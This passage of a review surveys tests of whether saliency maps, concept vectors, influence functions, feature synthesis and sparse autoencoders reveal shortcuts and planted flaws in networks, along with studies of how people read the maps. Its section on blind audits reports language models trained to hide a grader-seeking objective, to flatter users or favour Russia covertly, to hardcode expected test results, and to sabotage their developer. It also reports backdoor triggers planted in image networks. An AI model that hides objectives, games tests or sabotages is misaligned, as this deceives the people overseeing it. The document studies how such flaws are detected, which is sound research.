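On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the highest overlap when the maps were made with the plain gradient, 0.17 against 0.10 for ordinary training, but it did no better than guessing. On the site task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, but the network with the highest AUC had maps only slightly better than the ordinary network's. Across all runs on the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap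 and AUC. They now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure.

Some of these results are less informative than they seem. A random map has an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$ with a mask that covers a share $p$ of the image, which is 0.05 for a box that covers a tenth of it. Most of the maps in the view task may therefore have been little better than random, and differences of a few hundredths mean little. On both X-ray tasks, the search for the best settings set the penalty by Ross and colleagues to its lowest permitted strength, so those networks had hardly any penalty.

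ActDiff's success on the view task is doubtful for a similar reason. When the researchers allowed weaker penalties, the search selected a $\lambda$ of about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was still 0.71. They suspect the penalty has a strong effect even when $\lambda$ is tiny. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than the ordinary network's. Whatever the cause, the network's maps did not show the improvement.

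The researchers had chosen the penalty strength with validation images in which the link between site or view and disease was reversed. In an appendix, they gave the validation images the same link as the training images and set the strength to 1. On the view task, GradMask then had an AUC of 0.92 on the validation images and 0.37 on the test images, exactly the same as ordinary training. On the site task it still helped, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.64 for ordinary training. A developer therefore needs images from elsewhere to tune the penalty, and could have used those images to see the ordinary network fail without looking at a map.

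### A flaw that has no location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be "spatially defined". A mask can only mark which regions of an image a network should use. In the view task, the direction of the X-ray beam changed the appearance of the lungs, the shoulders and the rest of the torso, so a network that used only the lungs could still detect the direction.

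An invented X-ray with four pixels shows what the penalty does in such a case. Two pixels show the lungs and two the shoulders, and the scanner used for most of the sick patients makes every pixel brighter by 1. A network that averages all four pixels gives these patients an extra

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1+1+1+1) = 1$$

and its map covers the whole image. If the developer penalises the shoulders, training can move all the weight to the lungs, where the extra is

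$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1) = 1$$

The map now highlights only the lungs, but the network relies on the scanner just as much as before. Conversely, removing the brightness difference from the training images may fix the network without visibly changing its map.

This would explain why better maps accompanied better performance for the crosses, where the shortcut was a box in a corner, but not for the X-rays. It is only a suggestion, because the X-ray tasks also contained clues in specific locations, such as the shoulders. Viviano and colleagues mention another possibility, that the filters a network learns from patterns inside the mask also respond to similar patterns outside it. They also caution that their medical datasets were small and that the training and test images differed greatly.

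### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) later made a more controlled comparison in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, and a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, then tested them on images in which the shortcut was random.

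Two of their methods constrain the map. Let $e$ be the gradient map, scaled so that its values are positive and add up to 1, and let $M$ be the mask around the garment. The first method penalises whatever lies outside the mask, and the second penalises differences in shape between map and mask:

$$L_{\text{outside}} = \sum_{i \notin M} e_i, \qquad L_{\text{shape}} = 1 - \cos(e, M)$$

Two other methods use the same masks to change the training images. One also trains the network on the garment alone, with everything else replaced by a uniform colour. The other trains the network to give every class the same probability when the garment is covered.

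| Type of method | Largest average gain in accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constrains the map | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more of the map inside the mask, on average |
| Changes the training images | 4.8 points | More reliance on the garment |

Training partly guarantees the 14-point improvement. It reduces the first penalty, and the share of the gradient map inside the mask is 1 minus that penalty. If the networks had switched from the shortcut to the garment, maps from other attribution methods should have improved too. Maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are closely related to the gradient, improved similarly. Those from occlusion (covering patches of the image in turn), LIME and SHAP improved by smaller amounts and less consistently, which suggests that the penalties changed the gradients more than they changed what the networks relied on.

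If anything, the accuracy figures overstate the penalties' benefit, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the images with random shortcuts. But an average can also understate the gains when the shortcut was strong, which is where the improvements were clearest, because there was little to correct when it was weak.

Training on the garment alone worked best for the coloured square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. To confirm that the network now relied more on the garment, the researchers tested it on pictures of only the garment and pictures of only the shortcut. Accuracy generally rose on the garment pictures, and accuracy on the shortcut pictures became less dominant. Gains were smaller and less reliable for the colour cast, which was harder to remove because it also covered the garment. The transformer had less room for improvement but showed the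 same pattern.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness. They removed pixels in steps, once starting with those the map ranked as most important and once with the least important. Let $m_i$ and $l_i$ be 1 if the network still predicts the same class after step $i$ of the first and second sequence, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ steps in each sequence, the score gives most weight to the early ones:

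$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,(l_i - m_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

A faithful map should score high, because the prediction changes quickly in the first sequence and survives for longer in the second. Neither better maps nor better accuracy reliably raised the score. When the background matched the class in 95% of the training images, training the ResNet on the garment alone made it more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but lowered the score for all six attribution methods. When the researchers combined all four training methods to counter an equally predictive square, the ResNet became more accurate and relied more on the garment. Its maps also highlighted the garment more, but became less faithful. The likely reason is that training increased the map's emphasis on the garment more than the network's reliance on it.

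The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. The results for the two penalties may therefore have little bearing on ordinary networks, whose maps nobody has optimised. But map quality was also a poor guide to performance in the X-ray networks trained with ActDiff, the adversarial method or shuffled copies, and none of these methods optimises the map.

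### How a network can keep a shortcut that its map no longer shows

A penalty on the gradient applies only at the training images. Suppose a tag's brightness $t$ is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the network's output is $3t^2 - 2t^3$. The network relies only on the tag, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ does. But the slope is $6t - 6t^2$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore zero, and the tag is dark on every gradient map of the training images.

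*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) produced this effect in a small network with two inputs. The gradient for the forbidden input was almost zero at every training point, but the network's decision still varied with that input. Forcing the network to be smoother solved the problem but risked making it less sensitive to everything else. This loss of sensitivity may have occurred on photographs of skin lesions, where half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch next to them. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

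Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) write in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* that networks trained to produce clean Grad-CAM maps can learn to produce misleading ones, in which the background is dark but still influences the output. They add that penalising the map for one class isn't enough, because a network can use a tag to lower the scores of all the other classes. The tagged class then gets the highest score even though its own map never shows the tag. Piland and Sweet (2025) likewise found in *Divisive Decisions* that networks for two-class tasks generalised better when training used the maps for both the right and the wrong class.

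### When the training does help

Bassi and colleagues avoided these loopholes with considerable success. They used maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and penalised any relevance in the background, positive or negative, for every class. In one test they added a circle, triangle or square to photographs of three dog breeds, so that the shape revealed the breed. They scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct.

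| Training method | Shapes as in training | Shapes pointing to the wrong breed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.071 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.100 |
| Penalty on gradient maps | 0.851 | 0.299 |
| Penalty on relevance maps | 0.548 | 0.548 |

A network trained on the same photographs without any shapes scored 0.556, so the last method removed nearly all of the shortcut's effect. It also helped with shortcuts that nobody had planted. The researchers trained COVID-19 and tuberculosis detectors on X-rays mixed from several sources, with masks around the lungs, and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. The method raised the F1 score from 0.546 to 0.773 for COVID-19 and from 0.566 to 0.738 for tuberculosis. The gradient penalty barely changed the COVID-19 score (0.550) but raised the tuberculosis score to 0.663.

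Other researchers have improved the gradient penalty itself. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, require the gradient outside the mask to stay small even when those pixels change:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| A \odot \nabla_x f(x + A \odot \xi) \big\|$$

In the example with the tag, this penalty would also cover brightness values between 0 and 1, where the slope is as high as 1.5. On the skin lesions, accuracy in the worst group was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with the 2017 penalty and 78.2% with the new one. Heo and colleagues had earlier tried a method that doesn't use a map. It alters the pixels outside the mask during training and penalises wrong predictions on the altered images. On photographs of plants, its accuracy in the worst group was 78.5%, against 68.2% for the gradient penalty. On a harder version of MNIST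 with a decoy, the two methods reached 51.4% and 46.2% separately, and 95.8% together.

In the clearest successes, the shortcut lay largely outside the mask, and training limited how the output responds to the region outside it instead of only darkening one kind of map there. In the experiments with view shifts and colour casts, the shortcut was not largely outside the mask. Simple penalties on gradient or Grad-CAM maps often darken the map without limiting the output's response. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that good masks improve generalisation and poor ones harm it. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for a fifth of the training images were enough, but somebody has to know what to leave out of them. The masks for the skin lesions exclude only the coloured patch, and Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs contain other misleading cues.

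## Experiments with explanations other than saliency maps

Saliency maps are poor at detecting flaws that have no particular location in an image, such as reliance on a scanner's contrast. Other explanations relate a prediction to a concept or to training images, or describe the patterns a network responds to. Researchers have tested several of these on deliberately flawed models, but often without a correctly trained model for comparison.

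### Testing for a named concept

Concept activation vectors measure how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. To test for a hospital tag, a developer collects images with and without the tag and records the activations $h$ of one layer of the network for each image. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no tag" towards "tag". The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept for image $x$ is

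$$\nabla_h S_c(x) \cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has two neurons and only the first responds to the tag, so that $v = (1, 0)$. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2, and a stronger tag raises the score. If the gradient is (0, −1), the sensitivity is 0. A procedure called TCAV combines the sensitivities for many images of a class into one score.

In their 2022 study of tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues also applied TCAV to the networks that estimated a child's development from a hand X-ray. They tested the three shortcuts as concepts, along with six parts of the hand and forearm that a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, and correctly indicated that the normal networks did not rely on them. This is a clear advantage over the saliency maps, which showed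 the tag nearly as well for normal networks as for those that relied on it. But TCAV did not detect reliance on the blur, even though the blur was one of the concepts tested.

The method also failed to reveal a shortcut that nobody had named as a concept. The scores for the six anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks. That doesn't prove the scores were the same, but a developer who tested only those concepts would have had no reason to suspect a tag. Adebayo and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

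A developer who already suspects that a network relies on a tag can test this more simply by pasting the tag onto clean X-rays, as the researchers did to identify the flawed networks. TCAV is more useful for concepts that are hard to paste, such as a dog's floppy ears. It helped people in the paper's user study, where participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Those who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave the flawed network a median rating of 2, and were the only group to reject it.

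### Tracing a prediction to training images

Another kind of explanation lists the training images that most affected a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues ranked them with influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted slightly more during training:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta L(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

The two gradients show how each image's loss depends on the weights $\theta$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. With a single weight, gradients of 4 and 3 and a curvature of 2, the influence is −4 × 3 / 2 = −6. The negative sign means the training image lowers the loss on the test image. Because such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers calculated them for a linear model trained to imitate the network. The imitation was good, with a correlation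 of 0.87 between the two models' outputs, but the explanations describe the linear model rather than the network itself.

When the test image contained the shortcut, the top-ranked training images contained it more often for flawed networks than for normal ones. This was true of all three shortcuts, including the blur, which was hard to detect with TCAV or saliency maps. With clean test images, the researchers found no significant difference between flawed and normal networks. The developer therefore still has to choose a test image with the shortcut and notice what the top-ranked images have in common, which is easier for a tag than for a slightly blurred background.

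The ranking can even make a flawed network look better. A common quality score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's true class, and this share rose for the flawed networks. In an invented example, seven of the ten top-ranked images for a sound network might show children before puberty, while all ten might do so for a network that relies on the tag, because only that class has tags. A developer who checked the labels would then see a perfect score for the flawed network.

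### Pictures of what a layer responds to

Feature visualisation produces new images that strongly activate some part of a network. In one version, called a caricature, an algorithm looks for an image $x'$ that activates a layer in the same pattern as the original image $x$, only more strongly. It maximises $h(x') \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's activations for $x$. The result exaggerates whatever the layer detects in the original.

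Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether caricatures and four saliency methods can tell abnormal networks from normal ones. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds, and collected 24 abnormal ones. For each image, they compared the abnormal network's picture $z$ with the normal networks' pictures $z_1, \dots, z_n$, using a distance $d$ that reflects how different two images look to people:

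$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

A value well above 1 means that the picture differs from the normal pictures more than they differ from each other. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

All five methods detected nearly all of the ten networks with drastic changes to their training, such as heavy noise in the images. Most of those networks also had noticeably lower test accuracy, so a developer could find them without pictures. The other 14 networks had subtler flaws. Six had a backdoor, a planted rule that makes the network give wrong answers when a trigger appears in the image. Four were trained on photographs, some or all of which had the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Three were trained without any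 images of one class, and one was trained on images in which all faces were blurred.

| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Printed class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected every backdoor using photographs without the trigger, which none of the saliency methods did. They still detected five of the six backdoors with a different distance measure. But they were worse than integrated gradients at detecting the printed numbers, and no method detected the missing classes. Testing accuracy separately for each class would have revealed that flaw, because the networks' accuracy on the missing classes was zero.

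The saliency maps were better than the caricatures at identifying the images on which a backdoored network misbehaves. Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the abnormality score was higher for images with the trigger than for those without it. The saliency methods separated the two groups with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00. The caricatures of most layers did much worse, although those of the last layer tested reached an AUC of 0.93 for one network.

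The researchers acknowledge that these tests were easier than a developer's task, because developers rarely have 12 normal networks with the same design and training data. Half of the backdoored networks had also been trained with the trigger in 30% to 50% of their images. The researchers did not test additional normal networks to measure false alarms. If a thirteenth normal network's score were equally likely to take any rank among the 13, it would be the highest about 8% of the time.

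### Reconstructing a planted trigger

Saliency maps can reveal a trigger only if the developer has an image that contains it. Feature synthesis avoids this limitation by constructing an image, or a patch to paste into one, that makes the network predict a chosen class. If the network labels every picture with a fork as a cicada, a patch designed to produce "cicada" may look like a fork.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. Four were patches such as a smiley, four were styles such as a jaguar's pattern over the whole image, and four were everyday objects such as a fork. The patches and styles produced the planted answer in 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects in 31% to 43%. The researchers then made images with nine synthesis tools. For each tool, one hundred people saw its images for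 each trigger and chose the trigger from eight options. Another hundred did the same with the images from all nine tools.

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best tools, people chose correctly less than half of the time on average. The most successful tools altered the internal code of an image generator until its output fooled the network, or searched for natural photographs that resembled such outputs. No tool worked for the style triggers, which cover the whole image.

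The same paper tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, and compared each map with the patch's true position. Most had trouble beating an edge detector. Denain and Steinhardt interpret this result more favourably because most of the maps located the patch approximately. A developer might well notice a rough highlight over a smiley. The synthesis tools still have an advantage, because they don't require an image that contains the trigger.

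The multiple-choice questions made the task easier than a real search because the options always included the correct trigger. Feature synthesis produces strange patches for sound networks too, but every network in the survey had a trigger, so it did not measure how often people would see a trigger that isn't there. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

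### Readable features from random language models

For language models, a popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents a token as a long list of activations $x$. The autoencoder is a small additional network that approximates this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

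Each $d_j$ is a direction in activation space, and most of the $z_j$ are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. To check, they have another language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, then measure how well a model can predict from the description where the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran similar randomisation tests on sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. In the smallest models, the descriptions from the random copies scored noticeably lower. Scores fell to near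 chance only in a control that gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred.

A random network can have readable features because text has structure before any model processes it. Each word occurs in only a few places, and random weights may scramble its representation but still leave it distinguishable from other words. Similarly, a random filter can outline a dog because the photograph already contains the outline.

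Another measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of a feature's total activation, the entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to the word "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good description score doesn't prove that a feature came from learning, not that the features of trained models are meaningless. Entropy is unlikely to expose a wrongly trained model, though, because such a model has also learned abstract features.

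Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on real language models but kept some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. The best of these versions had an average description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. This result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds, because that version only had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its starting point, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could come from training. When the researchers froze the part that decides where each feature is active, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

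Their test on artificial data is more worrying for anyone looking for a rare flaw. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common features, so the dictionary could easily lack a feature for a rare trigger.

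### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Marks and colleagues organised one in 2025 with a language model trained to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in training, and to hide this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders as the tools for such audits. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting active autoencoder features. The audit shows that such tools can help find an unknown flaw, but a single model can't show how often they do.

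Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed versions of the Llama 3.3 70B model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if at least one was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. In this tool, an auxiliary model wrote many fragments of text, and the flawed model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internal activations helped with some models and made results worse for others. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The investigator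 detected this bias in 1 of 16 attempts without the autoencoder and in 8 with it, because the investigator used features related to regulation to decide what to ask. With two of the tools that only prompted the model, it detected the bias in 15 attempts.

Some failures resemble those of saliency maps. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming. These features indicated the right subject but not what the model did wrong, and the investigator then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Another tool shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the model often confessed to faults it didn't have. These false confessions distracted the investigator, whose success rate dropped to 22.3%.

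The published success rates also don't show whether the tools separate flawed models from sound ones. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and the main experiments did not include a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would produce this result one time in 32. But the sabotaging models were not trained to conceal their behaviour, so this was an easier test than one with a hidden objective.

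How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues gave small language models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the success of tools that read the models' activations still varied greatly. It was often lower when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, and much lower for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

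Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *AuditBench* found them among the most useful of the internal tools. But in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained oracles on models that used a secret word without revealing it, and the oracles developed a blind spot for that word.

Several of the more successful methods compare the suspicious model with an earlier version. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that additional training has made more likely, and found words related to a hidden objective even when most of the training text looked normal. This is practical for a developer who has retrained a model she trusts, since she has the original, but it can't reveal a flaw that both versions share.

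## Studies of what developers and lay people conclude from the maps

A map that reveals a flaw is useful only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. One obstacle is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's beliefs and to read unclear evidence as fitting them too. In this field, the concern goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which warned that people may mistake a map resembling an edge detector's output for an explanation. The paper did not test this on readers, but researchers have since run experiments with more than 3,500 people.

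People can misjudge a model from its saliency maps in different ways. Suppose a dog classifier relies on the grass, and its maps highlight the grass. A tester may overlook the highlighted grass. She may notice it but explain it away, for instance by deciding that the grass helps the classifier find the dog's outline. Or she may accept that the classifier relies on the grass and recommend it anyway because its answers are right. A clearer map would help only the tester who overlooked the grass.

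### Quality testers and a flawed dog classifier

In their 2020 paper testing maps on wrong labels and overwritten weights, Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a developer's situation. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and a saliency map. They then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

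The testers judged a normal network and four faulty cases. The first network was trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon behind every beagle. The second was trained on random labels, and the third had random weights in its top layer. In the fourth case, the normal network was used to classify breeds that were not in its training data.

In every network except the one with the backgrounds, the fault was visible in the predictions, because the predicted breeds were wrong. The testers firmly rejected these models and mostly cited the predictions rather than the maps as their reason. The paper describes the random labels as a test of mislabelled data, but this fault is much cruder than the one in its main experiment, where only 10% of the labels were wrong and most predictions were still right. Testers who rely on the predictions might not notice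 the fault in the main experiment.

The shortcut network was harder to judge. The testers judged it on photographs with the same backgrounds as in training, so the shortcut led it to the right breed. The table gives the average ratings, with medians in brackets.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 3.88 (4) | 3.77 (4) | 2.81 (3) |
| Network that relied on the background | 2.35 (2) | 1.98 (2) | 3.05 (3) |

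For each type of map, most testers said that the shortcut network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some of them recommended the model.

The abstract's conclusion that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" is harsher than these figures justify. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the testers rated the shortcut network 1.5 to 1.8 points below the normal one, a large difference on a five-point scale. With integrated gradients, they rated the shortcut network slightly higher, so those maps did not help them identify it as defective.

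It's unclear how much of the difference came from the maps, because no group rated the networks without them. Testers could also have noticed from the photographs alone that every beagle stood in a canyon. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. Testers who can't judge the predictions might pay more attention to the maps.

### Adding a control group and a warning

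In their 2022 study of tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers in the same way and included a control group that saw only the predictions. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The other groups saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores, or the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The researchers told some of the participants about possible shortcuts and left the others unaware. These are the median ratings:

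| | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only the predictions and had no warning gave both networks a 4, so the predictions evidently didn't reveal the flaw. SmoothGrad maps lowered the flawed network's rating to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. That is some help, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company deciding whether to release the model would have learned only that its testers were undecided. The influential training images lowered both networks' ratings to 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection of the flaw.

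The warning makes this study a rough test of confirmation bias, because it changes what people expect. If unwarned participants had misread the SmoothGrad maps because they expected a sound network, warned participants should have done better, but the two groups' medians were identical. The warned group's ratings of the flawed network with SmoothGrad also did not differ significantly from its ratings without any explanation. Warned participants did reject the flawed network when they saw TCAV scores, which are labeled with the concept they measure. Perhaps people had more trouble working out what a highlight in a saliency map meant than setting aside their expectations. Medians are a crude measure, though, because they can stay the same while many individual ratings change.

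### Odd maps next to good predictions

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, looked more closely at why people accept a model whose maps look wrong. They asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to guess people's ages from photographs. Some participants had no help, some saw a neural network's guess, and some also saw a map. The guess always came from the same fairly accurate network, but the map came from one of three sources:

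- the network itself, using integrated gradients
- a different network, trained on photographs in which the brightness of the background revealed the person's age
- a program that placed random blobs near the edge of the image, whatever the photograph showed

This separates the effect of a bad map from that of bad predictions. Afterwards, the participants rated the maps from 1 to 7.

| What participants saw | Average error of their guesses | Rating of the maps |
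|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 years | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 years | |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| Guess and a map from the background network | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

The network's guess helped, but the maps made no significant difference to participants' accuracy or trust. The researchers measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the network's. Introducing the network as a fallible teammate called Pat reduced the average error to 8.0 years, as much as showing its real maps did.

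Even the random maps got a rating above the middle of the scale, but the rating question asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Someone who easily understood that red meant "important" could give a high rating to a map she found absurd. The result for trust is also inconclusive. The data are compatible with random maps having no effect, but also with random maps moving people's guesses almost 1.5 years further from the network's, which the researchers say could be a sizeable effect.

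Some participants' comments showed that they had plainly seen the problem, and one described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another said that the network had done a poor job of recognising faces, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Only a few described using the map to check the network's guess, for example by considering the guess only when the highlights were near something relevant, such as the skin under the eyes.

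Following the network's guesses was a good decision in this experiment. On the photographs in the study, the network's average error was 8.5 years and unaided people's was 10.0, so anyone who rejected its guesses because of the random blobs would probably have done worse. The same reasoning would fail with a wrongly trained model. The background network's average error was 4.6 years on test photographs with the telltale backgrounds, while the good network's was 5.2 on the ordinary test photographs, so a tester who judged by whether the ages seemed correct would have had no reason to reject the background network.

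Experiments on models that use tables of numbers instead of images have also had mixed results. Chu and colleagues cite one on apartment prices, in which people who could see the workings of a simple linear model were worse at detecting its errors, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. They also mention a study of online advertising in which explanations helped users discover that the models were very limited.

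### Explanations for wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how far explanations persuade people that a prediction is correct. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that people had to rely on the explanation.

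The study tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and shows it as a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from the training images. The table shows how often participants believed a prediction.

| Images and method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
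| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

A bird prediction that people believe after seeing its Grad-CAM map is only slightly more likely to be correct than predictions overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 predictions are wrong. People shown the maps would believe about 579 of the 800 correct predictions and 134 of the 200 wrong ones. About 19% of the predictions they believed (134 of 713) would be wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions.

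Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias. The figures show that explanations barely helped people detect errors, but not that the explanations caused people to believe the predictions were correct. The study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a class name would have had nothing to judge. Participants who tend to answer "correct" when unsure would produce similar figures.

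Another task avoids this problem. Participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time when the network was wrong. People could thus often identify the network's prediction from the maps, but they couldn't tell that it was wrong.

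Part of the trouble was that people misread the maps. BagNet always predicts the class whose heat map contains the most evidence, shown in red, so participants could identify its prediction by choosing the reddest of four maps. On the birds, they did so only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look too similar to the human eye.

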